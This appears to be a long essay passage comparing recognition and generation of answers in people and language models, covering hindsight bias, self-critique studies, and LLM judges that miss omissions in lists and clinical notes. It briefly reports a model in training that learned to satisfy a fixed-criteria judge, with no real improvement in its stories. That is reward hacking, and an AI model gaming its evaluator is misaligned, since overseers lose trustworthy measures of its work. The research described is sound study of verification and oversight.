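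Sweklej and Balas got a more impressive result with a harder version of the task in *Semantic versus perceptual priming*. They added an unrelated word to each set of three linked words and gave people five seconds to study all four before picking the odd one out. When people did not know the linking word, they still picked correctly 46 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Some of this advantage may come from partial generation, because a person who notices that two of the words belong together can rule both out and has an even chance with the other two.

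Topolinski explains the hunches this way. Reading the three words partly activates the linking word in memory, which makes the set easier to read and produces a faint good feeling. In support, he found that people checking only whether all three words were real answered 57 milliseconds faster when the words had a link, though nobody had told them about links.

If he is right, the hunch, like a memory cue, works only when the answer is already in memory. People can also sense that a puzzle has an answer without sensing that there is a better answer than the one they have. The Candidate Masters knew enough chess to find the shorter mate, but they had no hunch that would have kept them looking for it.

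Hunches are harder to score outside the laboratory. Zander, Öllinger and Volz (2016), in *Intuition and Insight*, describe how the Getty Museum spent a year testing a supposedly ancient Greek statue. The tests suggested that it was genuine, but a former curator of another museum felt at a glance that something was wrong with it. Nobody has fully established whether the statue is a forgery, although people often tell the story as a triumph of intuition. Löffler (2025), in *Intuition*, adds that accurate and mistaken intuitions feel the same, and that psychologists' tests of intuition mostly do not correlate with one another. Skill at word puzzles is therefore weak evidence that someone's doubts about a statue or an invoice deserve attention.

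### Choosing among new ideas

People are often poor at choosing among new ideas, even though this requires only comparing ideas they already have. In 2006 Eric Rietzschel, Bernard Nijstad and Wolfgang Stroebe compared groups that brainstormed together with people who worked alone and then pooled their ideas. Those who worked alone produced more ideas, and more original ones, but the ideas they selected were no better than the groups' selections. Selection was about as good as picking at random. In later experiments, published in 2010, the same researchers found that people favoured feasible and desirable ideas over original ones. Telling people to choose creative ideas helped, but left them less satisfied with their choices.

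These people may not have passed over *better* ideas. A committee that needs a plan by next month has good reason to prefer a feasible idea to an original one. The quality scores also came from raters, as they did for the students' parking ideas, and nobody put the ideas into practice.

In a 2016 study of the circus industry, Justin Berg asked 339 professionals to forecast how well new acts would do with audiences, then checked the forecasts against the responses of more than 13,000 audience members. People who created acts judged other people's novel acts more accurately than managers did, but had no such advantage with their own. A laboratory experiment suggested that creators had this advantage because they both generate and evaluate ideas, while managers only evaluate them.

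This is a problem for the view that recognition is a separate and simpler skill, because managers who spend their working lives evaluating acts should then be at least as good at it as the people who invent them. Practice at generating ideas may help people imagine what an unfamiliar idea could become. Creators also have trouble judging their own acts, which suggests that a firm should have a proposal judged by someone who has experience generating options but didn't make the proposal.

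### Why a revealed option looks obvious

After somebody reveals an option, it is hard to remember how things looked before. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimate how likely each of several outcomes had been. He told some groups how the war had ended, giving each a different ending. People gave a higher probability to whichever outcome they believed had happened. They were largely unaware of this, and participants in further experiments overestimated what they and other people would have known without being told.

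This is hindsight bias. Baron and Hershey studied a different bias, outcome bias, in which people think worse of a decision because it turned out badly. An auditor could ignore how the new machine performed and still believe that any competent manager would have thought of the repair, because she can no longer imagine missing it.

In the chess study, Bilalić and colleagues showed both mates to 12 other experts and asked what share of players would find the shorter one. The experts predicted 86 percent of International Masters, 74 percent of Masters and 59 percent of Candidate Masters. One of them said, "You will have to find a harder problem than this." The actual figures were 50, 18 and 0 percent. No experts made predictions without seeing the solution, so the experiment cannot show how much of the error came from hindsight and how much from a general tendency to overestimate strong players.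 Still, an auditor is in much the same position as these experts, and usually knows less about the manager's work than they knew about chess.

When people fail to find an answer but see at once that it is right when shown it, hindsight can also make the answer seem easier to recognize than it was. Whoever gives the answer to a riddle usually also says that it is correct. The commentators on move 37 had to judge it without being told whether it was good, and at first they thought it was a mistake. With a published chess puzzle, the reader knows from the caption "White to play and win" that there is something to find, which nobody tells a player in the middle of a game.

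### How far an option is from its value

A fairer test of recognition would show judges the chosen option and the overlooked one side by side without saying which is better. The experimenter would then measure how much reasoning judges need to see the overlooked option's value. One way is to give a second group the same pair along with one step of the argument for the better option. If the second group does much better than the first, seeing the option was not enough to recognize its value.

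Recognizing "horse" takes no such help. With the queen's move, a club player who hears that the pawn cannot legally capture would probably work out the rest, while a beginner might need the whole sequence. No single remark would have been enough for move 37. Judging the repair requires an estimate of how long the old machine would keep running. If the workshop can give one, even an owner who knows nothing about machines can finish the comparison. Judging a new circus act may require seeing it performed in front of an audience rather than more reasoning.

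## Language models judging answers compared with producing them

When people judge work of their own, they usually remember producing it, which makes it hard to test judging and producing separately. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, normally starts each conversation with no record of the last one. Researchers can therefore ask it the same question many times, then have it pick the best answer as if someone else had written them.

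*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the generation-verification gap as the average quality of a model's answers after the model has filtered them by its own scores, minus their average quality before filtering.

Suppose a model has a 40 percent chance of answering any question correctly. It answers each question twice, and a judge picks one of the two answers. When only one is right, the judge picks it 80 percent of the time.

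| The two answers | How often this happens | Right after picking | Right with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| One right, one wrong | 48% | 38.4% | 48% |
| Both wrong | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | 54.4% | 64% |

Picking raises accuracy from 40 to 54.4 percent, a gap of 14.4 points. Picking at random would leave accuracy at 40 percent. The judge's skill matters only in the second row, where exactly one answer is right, because the choice makes no difference when both are right or both are wrong.

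More attempts help if each has an independent 40 percent chance of being right, since ten attempts would include a right answer 99.4 percent of the time. But a model could average 40 percent by always getting the same two questions in five right and always failing the rest. Picking from several attempts at each question would then gain nothing. The manager with the broken machine may have been in this position if she could think only of buying a new one.

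A small gap can therefore mean that the judge is poor or that the answers left little room for improvement. A model that is right 99 percent of the time can gain at most one percentage point. To allow for this, Song and colleagues also calculate a relative gap, which divides the gain by the room for improvement. In the example, the relative gap is 14.4 divided by 60, or 24 percent.

A large gap doesn't prove good judgement either. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports positive gaps from majority voting, which picks the most common answer without judging any of the answers. If the model in the example answers three times and its wrong answers never match each other, voting (with ties broken at random) raises accuracy to 49.6 percent.

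Song and colleagues collected 128 answers per question from several families of models, mostly on mathematics problems. The smallest models got some answers right, but they had no gap with nearly all the ways of asking them to judge. With some ways of asking, the relative gap grew steadily with the amount of computation used in a model's initial training. Most models gained nothing on questions that required retrieving information, which makes sense if a model that lacks a fact also has no basis for recognizing it.

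### Critiques for human readers

Measurements of this kind go back to Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. At OpenAI, they trained models to summarize one aspect of a text, to say whether a summary had a flaw, and to describe the flaw in words. They then compared three measures:

- **Generator:** the average quality of a single answer.
- **Discriminator:** the quality of the better-looking of two answers, when the model picks by its own estimate of whether each has a flaw.
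- **Critique:** the quality of the answer picked when the model writes a criticism of each and a person judges how serious the criticisms are.

Both ways of picking an answer beat taking a single answer, except on tasks the models could not do at all. The discriminator did better on summaries and 3-SAT, a logic puzzle, while critiques did better on adding six-digit numbers and reading-comprehension questions.

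Saunders and colleagues took the discriminator's lead on summaries to mean that the models had relevant knowledge they were not putting into words. They also mention the less interesting possibility that the discriminator recognized the style of certain writers and had learned that those writers made more mistakes. Critiques have their own advantage. Because a person (or, for the puzzles, a program) checks them, a model can propose a criticism it has little confidence in, and the checker can reject it.

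The same researchers tested whether a model's critiques help people find flaws in summaries of long passages. Readers worked either alone or with eight criticisms from the model. The writers of some summaries had deliberately planted a flaw that was hard to spot. Readers found the planted flaw 27 percent of the time alone and 45 percent of the time with the model's help. The writers of these misleading summaries accepted 71 percent of the criticisms from assisted readers and 73 percent of those from unassisted readers, so the help did not make readers much less careful.

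This is good evidence that pointing out a flaw makes it easier to recognize, although readers with help still missed more than half of the planted flaws. The largest increase was in criticisms that a summary leaves something out. In one example from the training data, a summary describes a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the setting is a video game. Readers could confirm an omission like this in the story, whereas the manager had no document that mentioned the workshop.

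Those models learned only by imitating human examples. Developers have since made large gains in mathematics and programming with reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. Much of the later research also leaves out the human reader and studies whether a model can improve its answers using its own judgement.

### Early results against easy checking

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) presented evidence that a model can write well without being a good judge. It compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 sets of language tasks, such as continuing a dialogue or summarizing an article. On ten of the sets, at least one of the models beat people at producing an answer but did worse than people at picking the right answer from a list.

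Both comparisons are with people, so they do not show that the models were worse at picking answers than at producing them. A model can be better at picking than at producing and still pick less accurately than people. The more useful result is that GPT-4 picked the right summary of a news article every time when the alternatives were obviously off topic, but only 19 percent of the time when they were subtly wrong. A score for picking therefore means little unless readers know how close the options were.

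In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review their own answer, and answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5 percent to 91.5 percent after one round of review and to 89 percent after two.

GPT-4's high starting accuracy partly explains why its score fell after review. It began with 191 right answers on 200 problems, leaving only nine to correct. A reviewer that fixed all nine but made 5 percent of the right answers wrong would have gained nothing. GPT-4 ended with 178 right answers, a net loss of 13.

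Huang and colleagues found that some earlier studies reporting successful self-correction had used the answer key to decide when the model should stop, which kept it from changing any right answers. On the same kind of problem, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9 to 84.3 percent with the key but fell slightly without it.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on puzzles that a simple program can check. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. Graph coloring requires coloring points so that no two connected points share a color. Blocksworld asks for a series of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with the names disguised. GPT-4 had up to 15 attempts at each puzzle, and either GPT-4 or the program judged whether each answer was right.

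| Puzzle | One attempt | GPT-4 checks and criticizes | Program says only right or wrong | Program checks fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 28% |
| Graph coloring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 9% |

In the last column, GPT-4 tried the same question again without feedback. It did about as well as when it was told that its earlier answers were wrong, so most of the benefit came from many attempts and a reliable checker.

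GPT-4 was poor at checking graph colorings. In a separate test, it rejected 113 of 118 correct ones. Overall, 72.4 percent of its judgements were right, but it would have scored 76.4 percent by rejecting every coloring. Graph coloring is in NP because a program can check a coloring by looking at each connection once, but GPT-4 evidently wasn't using that method.

### Self-critique in newer models

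Self-critique later had one of its clearest successes in Blocksworld. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, gave models the puzzle's rules and told them to check their own plans one move at a time. For each move, the model had to decide whether the rules allowed it and work out where the blocks would be afterwards. If it found a mistake, it wrote a new plan, with access to its earlier plans and criticisms.

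Gemini 1.5 Pro improved from 49.8 to 89.3 percent on Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68 to 89.5 percent. On a related set of problems, the majority verdict of five critiques gave results close to those from a program checker. The smaller Gemma 2 27B did not improve on Blocksworld.

These results suggest that some of the earlier failures came from asking models for a verdict without giving them a method for reaching one. Bohnet and colleagues point out that planning puzzles state their rules, which lets a model check a plan step by step. An auditor can similarly check an invoice line by line, but she has no rule for deciding which alternatives to consider.

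All of these models date from 2024. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, already do much of their checking along the way. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that additional rounds of self-correction only marginally improved reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. This suggests that they have already caught the errors they can catch. If so, the remaining errors are the ones they are worst at noticing.

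*RiddleBench* (2025) tested this more directly by asking a reasoning model, QwQ 32B, to judge flawed reasoning. The model flagged the flaw in 44.1 percent of cases when the reasoning came from another model, but in only 17.3 percent when the reasoning was its own. *RiddleBench* attributes the difference to a bias in favor of its own work. The difference could also arise because the model's own flawed reasoning comes from problems it got wrong, and it would probably have trouble judging any answer to those problems. A fair test would show it other models' mistakes on the same problems.

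Noticing an error and fixing it are also different abilities. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) gave models 500 school mathematics problems and then asked them about the ones they got wrong.

| Model | Wrong answers | Recognized as wrong | Corrected in one attempt without hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 137 (82%) | 45 (27%) |
| DeepSeek | 30 | 17 (57%) | 5 (17%) |

GPT-3.5, the weaker model, appears to be the better detector, possibly just because it rejects more answers, right or wrong. The test cannot rule this out because it included only wrong answers. DeepSeek also made far fewer errors, probably on harder problems. The gap between recognizing and correcting errors is more informative, since a model cannot correct an answer just by rejecting it. With up to three rounds of checking and solving again, GPT-3.5 corrected 114 of its errors and DeepSeek corrected six.

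Models can also check answers poorly because they have had little training in it. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training small models to judge their own solutions made them much more accurate at it, and better at judging other models' solutions and correcting errors partway through their reasoning. The older figures for self-critique are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do. Problems with the tests, such as leaving out right answers, can affect results for any generation of models.

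### Facts that models recognize before they can state them

Factual questions avoid some of these complications because they require no reasoning. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each fact. After each pass through the material, they tested whether a model could state the fact and tell a true version from a false one.

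Every model learned to recognize the facts before it could state them. At some stages, recognition was well above chance while the models could state almost none of the facts. When training continued on unrelated facts, their ability to state the old ones collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly and leveled off.

This resembles the usual advantage of recognition over recall in memory experiments, where guessing also helps recognition more than recall. Davidson and colleagues account for guessing in their definition of the gap. They also note that the choice of false answer matters, since "Banana" is easier to reject as the capital of France than "London".

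GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 models showed a similar pattern when tested on stock-index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For obscure or older events, the models could neither state the number nor recognize it. With more coverage they could recognize it, and with still more they could also state it. They could not state the winning lottery numbers, which few people write about, for any year. Nobody outside the companies knows how often each number appeared in the training data, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented facts.

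After a fact changed, models were instead better at producing the correct answer than at judging answers. Davidson and colleagues trained models on one answer and then on a new one, for instance a different cure for the same disease. The models gave the new answer when asked for the cure, but when asked whether each answer was correct, they answered yes for both. The training material had not included any statement that the old answer was wrong.

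A model can produce the better answer and still approve the worse one when it sees that answer alone. This matters more to people who use models to review decisions than the general advantage of recognition does. If a reviewer asks whether an outdated choice is acceptable, the model may say yes, even though it would have recommended something else if she had asked what to do.

In *Recognized but Not Produced*, Pardasani and Singh (2026) found that language models were much better at picking the right word for a relative than at using it in a message. Hindi, for example, has separate words for a father's elder brother (*tau*) and younger brother (*chacha*). They asked models to write a birthday greeting or wedding invitation to a specified relative in Hindi, Tamil or Korean, and separately to pick the right word from four options. GPT-OSS-120B picked the right word 90.67 percent of the time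 but used it in only 36 percent of its messages. Llama-3.3-70B scored 77.92 and 24.24 percent.

Guessing explains little of this. After the usual correction for four options, the scores for picking are still about 88 and 71 percent. But the researchers did not choose wrong options that were close to the right one, so a model might rule out three words for very different relatives without being able to tell *tau* from *chacha*. Writing a message also requires more than picking a letter. Llama picked the right Korean word every time, yet none of its 162 Korean messages contained any Korean script. Pardasani and Singh therefore describe the difference as a gap between test formats and do not claim that the models fully knew the words.

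### Picking the best of several stories

Stories have no answer key. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, had small models write several stories from the same prompt, compare every pair, and pick the story that won most often. GPT-5.2 then judged the chosen story against others from the same model. The chosen stories won more than half the time even when the model had only two to choose from. Their advantage grew with the number of stories, and it was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model than for the 4-billion-parameter one.

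To improve the smaller model's writing, Motwani and colleagues trained it with a frozen copy of itself as the judge. People preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5 percent of the time. This is evidence that the model's preferences contained information about quality that its own writing had not used. It is stronger evidence than agreement between two language models, which may share the same tastes.

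The training method mattered a great deal. When the researchers rewarded a model for its score on a fixed list of criteria, the model learned to satisfy the judge, and its score rose almost to the maximum while the stories showed no consistent improvement. Comparing stories in pairs and adding new criteria every 100 steps kept the stories improving for more than 1,000 steps. A judge can be good enough to pick from a handful of ordinary stories and still fail when a model being trained has thousands of chances to find its weaknesses.

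Training can also narrow or close the gap. In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026), Feng, Zhang and colleagues had three small models answer mathematics questions in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and trained them using the last answer as a reference. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 points, depending on the test, and the average gap shrank by 26 to 40 percent. Song and colleagues found that self-improvement reduced the gap to zero within a few rounds. The size of the gap on a given task can therefore change as a model is trained.

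### When none of the options is right

Unlike most multiple-choice tests, those in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) don't always include a correct option. One problem is to match two groups, such as workers and firms, according to their preferences. A matching is "super-stable" if no worker and firm who aren't partners would both be at least as happy with each other as with their current partners. Sometimes no such matching exists. For example, if two workers and two firms are all indifferent between their possible partners, every matching leaves a worker and a firm who aren't partners but would be just as happy together.

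The researchers showed models four or five candidate solutions and asked them to pick one that met a given requirement or answer "none of the above." In half of the cases, no solution existed.

| Model | Chose "none" when it was right | Chose "none" when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 61% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 56% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3% | 0% |

The models were always right when they chose "none," but they often picked a candidate when none was suitable. With a suitable candidate in half the cases, the chance that a pick came from a case without one was 28 percent for GPT-5.2 and 49 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A pick by Claude Sonnet 4.5 was therefore almost no evidence that a suitable candidate was there. The models usually went wrong by picking a candidate that met a weaker version of the requirement.

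Hosseini and colleagues also had models look for a solution themselves and let them return an empty answer if there was none. This changed the direction of the errors. In markets of size 10, GPT-5.2 found a super-stable matching in 87 percent of the cases that had one and correctly reported that none existed in 65 percent of the others. In markets of size 30, it was right in 97 percent of the cases without a solution but found no solution in any of the cases that had one, because it returned an empty or unusable answer almost every time.

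The models' reasoning on the small markets shows that they went through possible matchings and checked them one by one, so they were detecting that a solution existed mainly by trying to generate it. Writing and running code helped on small markets because it could do the same exhaustive search, but that search became too slow on larger ones.

### Which of the four tasks the models performed

Most of the evidence for a generation-verification gap, including the best-of-two example, the stories and the words for relatives, comes from comparison, where a model picks among several answers. When a model picks the best of ten stories it wrote, it compares them with each other without judging whether it could have written a better one.

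Judging a single answer is harder to classify. If an answer to a mathematics problem is wrong, a better one must exist, so self-critique counts as detection under the definition used here. "None of the above" is a series of such judgements, which the model can make by checking the four or five candidates. Models had to determine whether a solution existed anywhere only in the version where they looked for one themselves. An empty answer there amounts to certification that no solution exists, and GPT-5.2's score was most misleading on this task.

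But a wrong answer usually contains an error of commission, such as a faulty sum or an illegal move, which a judge can find by examining the answer. The manager's purchase contained no such error. Her mistake was like coloring a graph correctly with four colors when three would have been enough. Stechly and colleagues' program would have instantly confirmed that no two connected points shared a color and reported nothing wrong.

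## Language models asked what is missing

To test whether language models notice omissions like the manager's, researchers remove something themselves, so they know what is missing. The tests differ mainly in whether the model can check against a complete original, a rule, or a differently worded record of the same events.

### Missing lines with the original alongside

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) used the most lenient of these tests. They showed models a document next to a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked for the missing lines. The 4,302 documents were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to computer code. A simple program could find every missing line by going through the two versions once.

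The score, F1, is twice the number of missing lines the model correctly lists, divided by the sum of the number it lists and the number actually missing. If ten lines are missing and the model lists 12, of which eight are right, it scores 16/22, or 73 percent. A model that copied out a whole 100-line poem would list all ten missing lines but score only 18 percent.

Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, averaging 71.2 percent when it could reason before answering and 63.6 percent when it could not. The table gives scores without extra reasoning for three models the researchers studied more closely. The last column gives their scores when a marker in the copy showed where each missing line had been.

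| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code | Average | Average with gaps marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5% | 91.4% | 35.7% | 66.9% | 83.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8% | 58.7% | 29.0% | 40.2% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.2% | 45.0% | 31.3% | 35.5% | 52.1% |

The same models were far better at finding insertions. When Fu and colleagues added lines instead of removing them, all three scored nearly 99.5 percent on poems and at least 86.2 percent on code. But the added lines came from Harry Potter, which is easy to spot in a code change without consulting the original, while a removed line leaves nothing odd behind. Adding lines by the same poet would have made a fairer comparison and would probably have narrowed the difference.

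Models also scored worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that scattered gaps are harder to follow than long ones, but the scoring could produce the same pattern. A model that always finds 80 percent of the missing lines and wrongly lists 2 percent of the remaining ones would score 88 percent on a 100-line poem with 50 lines missing, but 73 percent with five missing.

Fu and colleagues propose that the difficulty comes from attention, the mechanism by which these models use the text they are given. The model computes a "key" for each piece of text and uses the keys to find the pieces relevant to its next word. A removed line has no key in the copy, so the model can't find it this way. Fu and colleagues tested this idea with the markers, which helped every model.

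This is suggestive, but the markers also made the task easier in a way unrelated to attention. They showed how many lines were missing and where, so the model only had to look up the missing text, not detect the gaps. The missing line also still has a key in the original, so the model could find it there and then look for a match in the copy. The experiment shows that pointing to a gap helps, but it doesn't establish why models miss unmarked ones.

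These scores are for models from 2025 or earlier. In June 2026 the AbsenceBench website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still ranked Gemini 2.5 Flash first and had no results for newer models. Current models may do much better, and one that can run code could just compare the two files.

### Judging the members of a set and listing them

In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models 15 words and, in place of an original, a rule such as "contains a double letter". The model judged one word at a time in one version of the task and listed all the words that fitted the rule in the other. Both versions supply every candidate, so a model that can judge each word has all the knowledge it needs to make the list.

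The researchers scored both versions by F1, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also asked some of the models to write a short program that applied the rule, then ran each program on the same words. All the models were from the Qwen2.5 family and answered without reasoning first.

| Size (billions of parameters) | Judging one word at a time | Listing the words | Writing a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.599 | 0.259 | 0.999 |
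| 7 | 0.657 | 0.405 | 0.978 |
| 14 | 0.761 | 0.475 | 0.999 |
| 72 | 0.769 | 0.483 | Not tested |

Larger models made better lists, but even they were worse at listing than at judging. The result was clearer in a second version with numbers and rules such as "divisible by 3", where the models judged single numbers almost perfectly (0.94 to 1.00) but scored only 0.66 to 0.79 when listing them.

The prompt stated the rule, and the model only had to translate it into code. Still, the programs show that the models understood the rules, which eliminates the explanation that they did not know what to look for.

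Some of the errors came from how the models wrote out their answers. In a follow-up, 42 percent of what the smallest model wrote was not among the 15 words. Chen and colleagues therefore also had the models mark every word yes or no on a form, which kept them from inventing words or stopping too early. With the form, the 14-billion-parameter model improved from 0.396 to 0.528, still well below the 0.761 it reached when judging words one at a time.

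Reasoning nearly eliminated the gap between judging and listing. GPT-5.1 scored 0.932 for judging and 0.673 for listing without reasoning, and 0.984 and 0.976 with it. Claude Opus 4.8's listing score rose from 0.881 to 0.964, slightly below its near-perfect judging score. Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to models having room to apply the rule to each word in turn, which turns the listing task into 15 judging tasks.

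This works because the rule is short and the words to go through are already given. Chen and colleagues also had models write test suites, sets of checks that a program must pass. A suite in effect defines which programs count as correct, but no short rule generates it. The Qwen2.5 models judged whether programs were correct with F1 scores between 0.74 and 0.90, yet on one benchmark their suites accepted only 19 to 42 percent of the correct programs. Reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.8 considerably on this task but did not close the gap, and it did not help GPT-5.1.

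The test suites are weaker evidence about omissions, however. They rejected good programs mostly because of wrong expected answers or requirements that nobody had asked for. A reviewer can find these errors of commission by reading the suite.

They also illustrate a simple way to detect that a definition is too narrow. Chen and colleagues ran each suite on one program they knew to be correct and discarded every suite that rejected it. Only 5 to 39 percent of suites survived, but those wrongly rejected at most about 5 percent of other correct programs, compared with 58 to 92 percent before this filtering. The error rate was somewhat higher for programs written by less similar models. One correct program was enough to show that a suite was too narrow, much as the repair shows that the manager's list is, but somebody had to have that program already.

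### Reviewing a list that may be incomplete

If models make incomplete lists, a second model could review them. Chen and colleagues tested this with lists of synonyms from WordNet, a database of English words. They left some lists complete, added two wrong words to others, and removed two correct words from the rest. The reviewing model had to say which words to remove and which to add.

| Reviewer (billions of parameters) | Planted extras found | Planted omissions found | Words added per complete list |
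|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 71% | 10% | 1.1 |
| 14 | 86% | 15% | 1.2 |
| 72 | 86% | 38% | 5.5 |

The two smaller models found planted extras about six to seven times as often as planted omissions. The largest seems to have improved, but it also added more than five words to lists that were already complete, so some of its successes probably came from adding a lot of words. (WordNet leaves out some genuine synonyms, so not all of those additions were mistakes.)

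The same problem arises with GPT-5.1, whose results looked much more balanced at first. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the word rules, because what counts as a synonym is fuzzy, and showed the reviewer all 15 candidates. GPT-5.1 found 94 percent of the extras and 64 percent of the omissions. But it also removed something from 64 percent of the correct lists and added something to 54 percent of them. Subtracting these false alarms leaves +0.30 for extras and +0.09 for omissions, and the second figure is not reliably different from zero.

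Subtracting false alarms gives only a rough score, because the reviewer had to name the removed word to get credit for an omission, while any addition to a correct list counted as a false alarm. On synonyms, GPT-5.1 found 57 percent of the omissions but scored −0.27 for them because it added words to correct lists so often. For the word rules, the difference between extras and omissions appears even before the subtraction, so its direction is easier to trust than its size.

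The word-rule result also doesn't fit well with the idea that models miss omissions because there is nothing to look at, since the missing words were visible among the 15 candidates. GPT-5.1 could have found them by checking each candidate that was not on the list, but it apparently did not do this reliably.

In the synonym version, the reviewer has to think of the candidate words herself. Chen and colleagues point out that even if she could perfectly judge any word she thought of, she could not certify a list of synonyms as complete. To do that, she would also have to think of every word that belonged on it or know how many there should be.

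Asking the same model again has limited benefit. Chen and colleagues had models attempt a list ten times, pooled the answers, and asked the same model to judge each one. The pooled answers contained at most 55 percent of the correct items, and the final lists were no better overall than a single attempt. The models judged their own doubtful suggestions poorly, although they had done well when the researchers chose which wrong answers to show them.

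A review that mostly removes entries will make a list more accurate but no more complete. Chen and colleagues saw signs of this in 43,227 scored items from a commercial product for schools, where ten language models had written test questions. Fill-in-the-blank questions needed a key with every acceptable answer, and a separate automated grader examined the results. Of 2,586 failures on open questions, the grader attributed 316 to an answer missing from the key and 33 to a wrong answer in it. Over successive rounds of review, wrong answers in the key became rarer and missing answers became more common.

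The ratio of about ten to one is only a rough indication. When the grader regraded open questions it had failed, it failed them again only 25 percent of the time. An answer key with three entries can also omit any number of right answers but include at most three wrong ones. Chen and colleagues present these data as support for the direction of the effect, which seems fair.

Incomplete answer keys can also do harm when developers use them to train other models. In one experiment, a small model learned to name a number that met a description, and got a reward if its answer was in the key. Training with a key that another model had written, which had 93 percent of the right answers, left the small model 1.9 percentage points less accurate than training with the full key. For synonyms, the written key had only 51 percent of the right answers, and the loss was 18.5 points. The synonym figure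 probably overstates the harm, because WordNet supplied both the full key and the final test.

### Missing facts in clinical notes

Doctors increasingly use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Three published audits found that omissions made up 54 to 86 percent of the errors in these notes. Companies often check the notes with a model judge, a second language model that reads both the transcript and the note to look for problems.

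Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether LLM judges notice omissions. They checked notes against the transcript, then made copies with one flaw each. Their main test used 293 copies with a fact removed, such as an allergy, 202 with something added or altered, and 112 unflawed notes.

Removing a fact from the notes was difficult because almost a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed the researchers' checks, so the researchers also kept copies in which part of the fact, or a full restatement of it, remained elsewhere.

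The main measure is paired discrimination, the share of pairs in which the judge gives the flawed note a lower score than the unflawed one, counting ties as half. The judge scores the two notes separately. In one setup, the note with an omission scored lower in 27 percent of pairs and tied in 63 percent, which gives 0.27 + 0.63/2, or about 0.585. A judge that ignored the flaw would get 0.5.

The judge never sees the two notes side by side, so its task is to detect the flaw, and only the researchers make the comparison. This is close to the planted-flaw experiment Leike proposed.

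Fox and colleagues tried eight designs, which differed in what the judge had to check, whether it gave a verdict or a score, and whether they asked it once or eight times. Paired discrimination ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content, but only from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

The lower end of the second range is unsurprising, because four of the eight designs checked only whether the transcript supported what was in the note, and a note with a fact removed passes that test. The four designs that also checked whether anything important was missing scored between 0.54 and 0.63. These scores are still poor, and they are the fairer measure of how well the judges detect omissions.

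Paired discrimination also overstates how useful a judge would be in practice, where it has to decide whether to flag a single note without an unflawed version to compare it with. The best design by paired discrimination flagged 8.3 percent of notes with an omission, barely more than the 6.5 percent it flagged of notes without one. Two designs flagged 40 to 42 percent of the notes with omissions, but also 32 percent of the complete ones.

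Rewording the prompt, taking more votes and having a program search for better prompts mostly made judges flag more notes or fewer, whether or not anything was missing. One change helped a little. Fox and colleagues took a judge from their own company's product, whose original prompt said that omissions were not errors, and told it to report omissions. Detection rose from 16.4 to 25.6 percent, while false alarms stayed at 12.1 percent.

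The failure is also more severe in some models than in others. The eight designs used a GPT model. A Gemini model given one of the same prompts flagged about 20 percent of notes with omissions and 2 percent of complete notes. Gemini still did much better on added or altered content, with paired discrimination of 0.96, compared with 0.68 for omissions.

### Listing the facts and then checking each one

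The question "Is anything missing?" gives the judge nothing specific to look for. Fox and colleagues replaced it with a series of narrower questions. The judge first lists the facts that the transcript establishes, then checks the note for each one in turn, such as the allergy to clindamycin or the result of the abdominal examination.

They tested two versions. The first is a pipeline of separate steps. One step lists the facts without seeing the note, another removes doubtful facts and grades the rest by importance, and a third looks for each fact in the note. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

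The second version uses a single prompt, written by a prompt-optimizing program during the earlier search. The prompt told the model to list the facts and then check them, but this had little effect then because the judge had no room to reason. When Fox and colleagues reran it with room to reason, it became their most sensitive detector. They flagged a note if it scored below 10 out of 10 in at least two of three runs.

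| Method | Paired discrimination, added or altered content | Paired discrimination, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight designs | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Pipeline | 0.66 | 0.80 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
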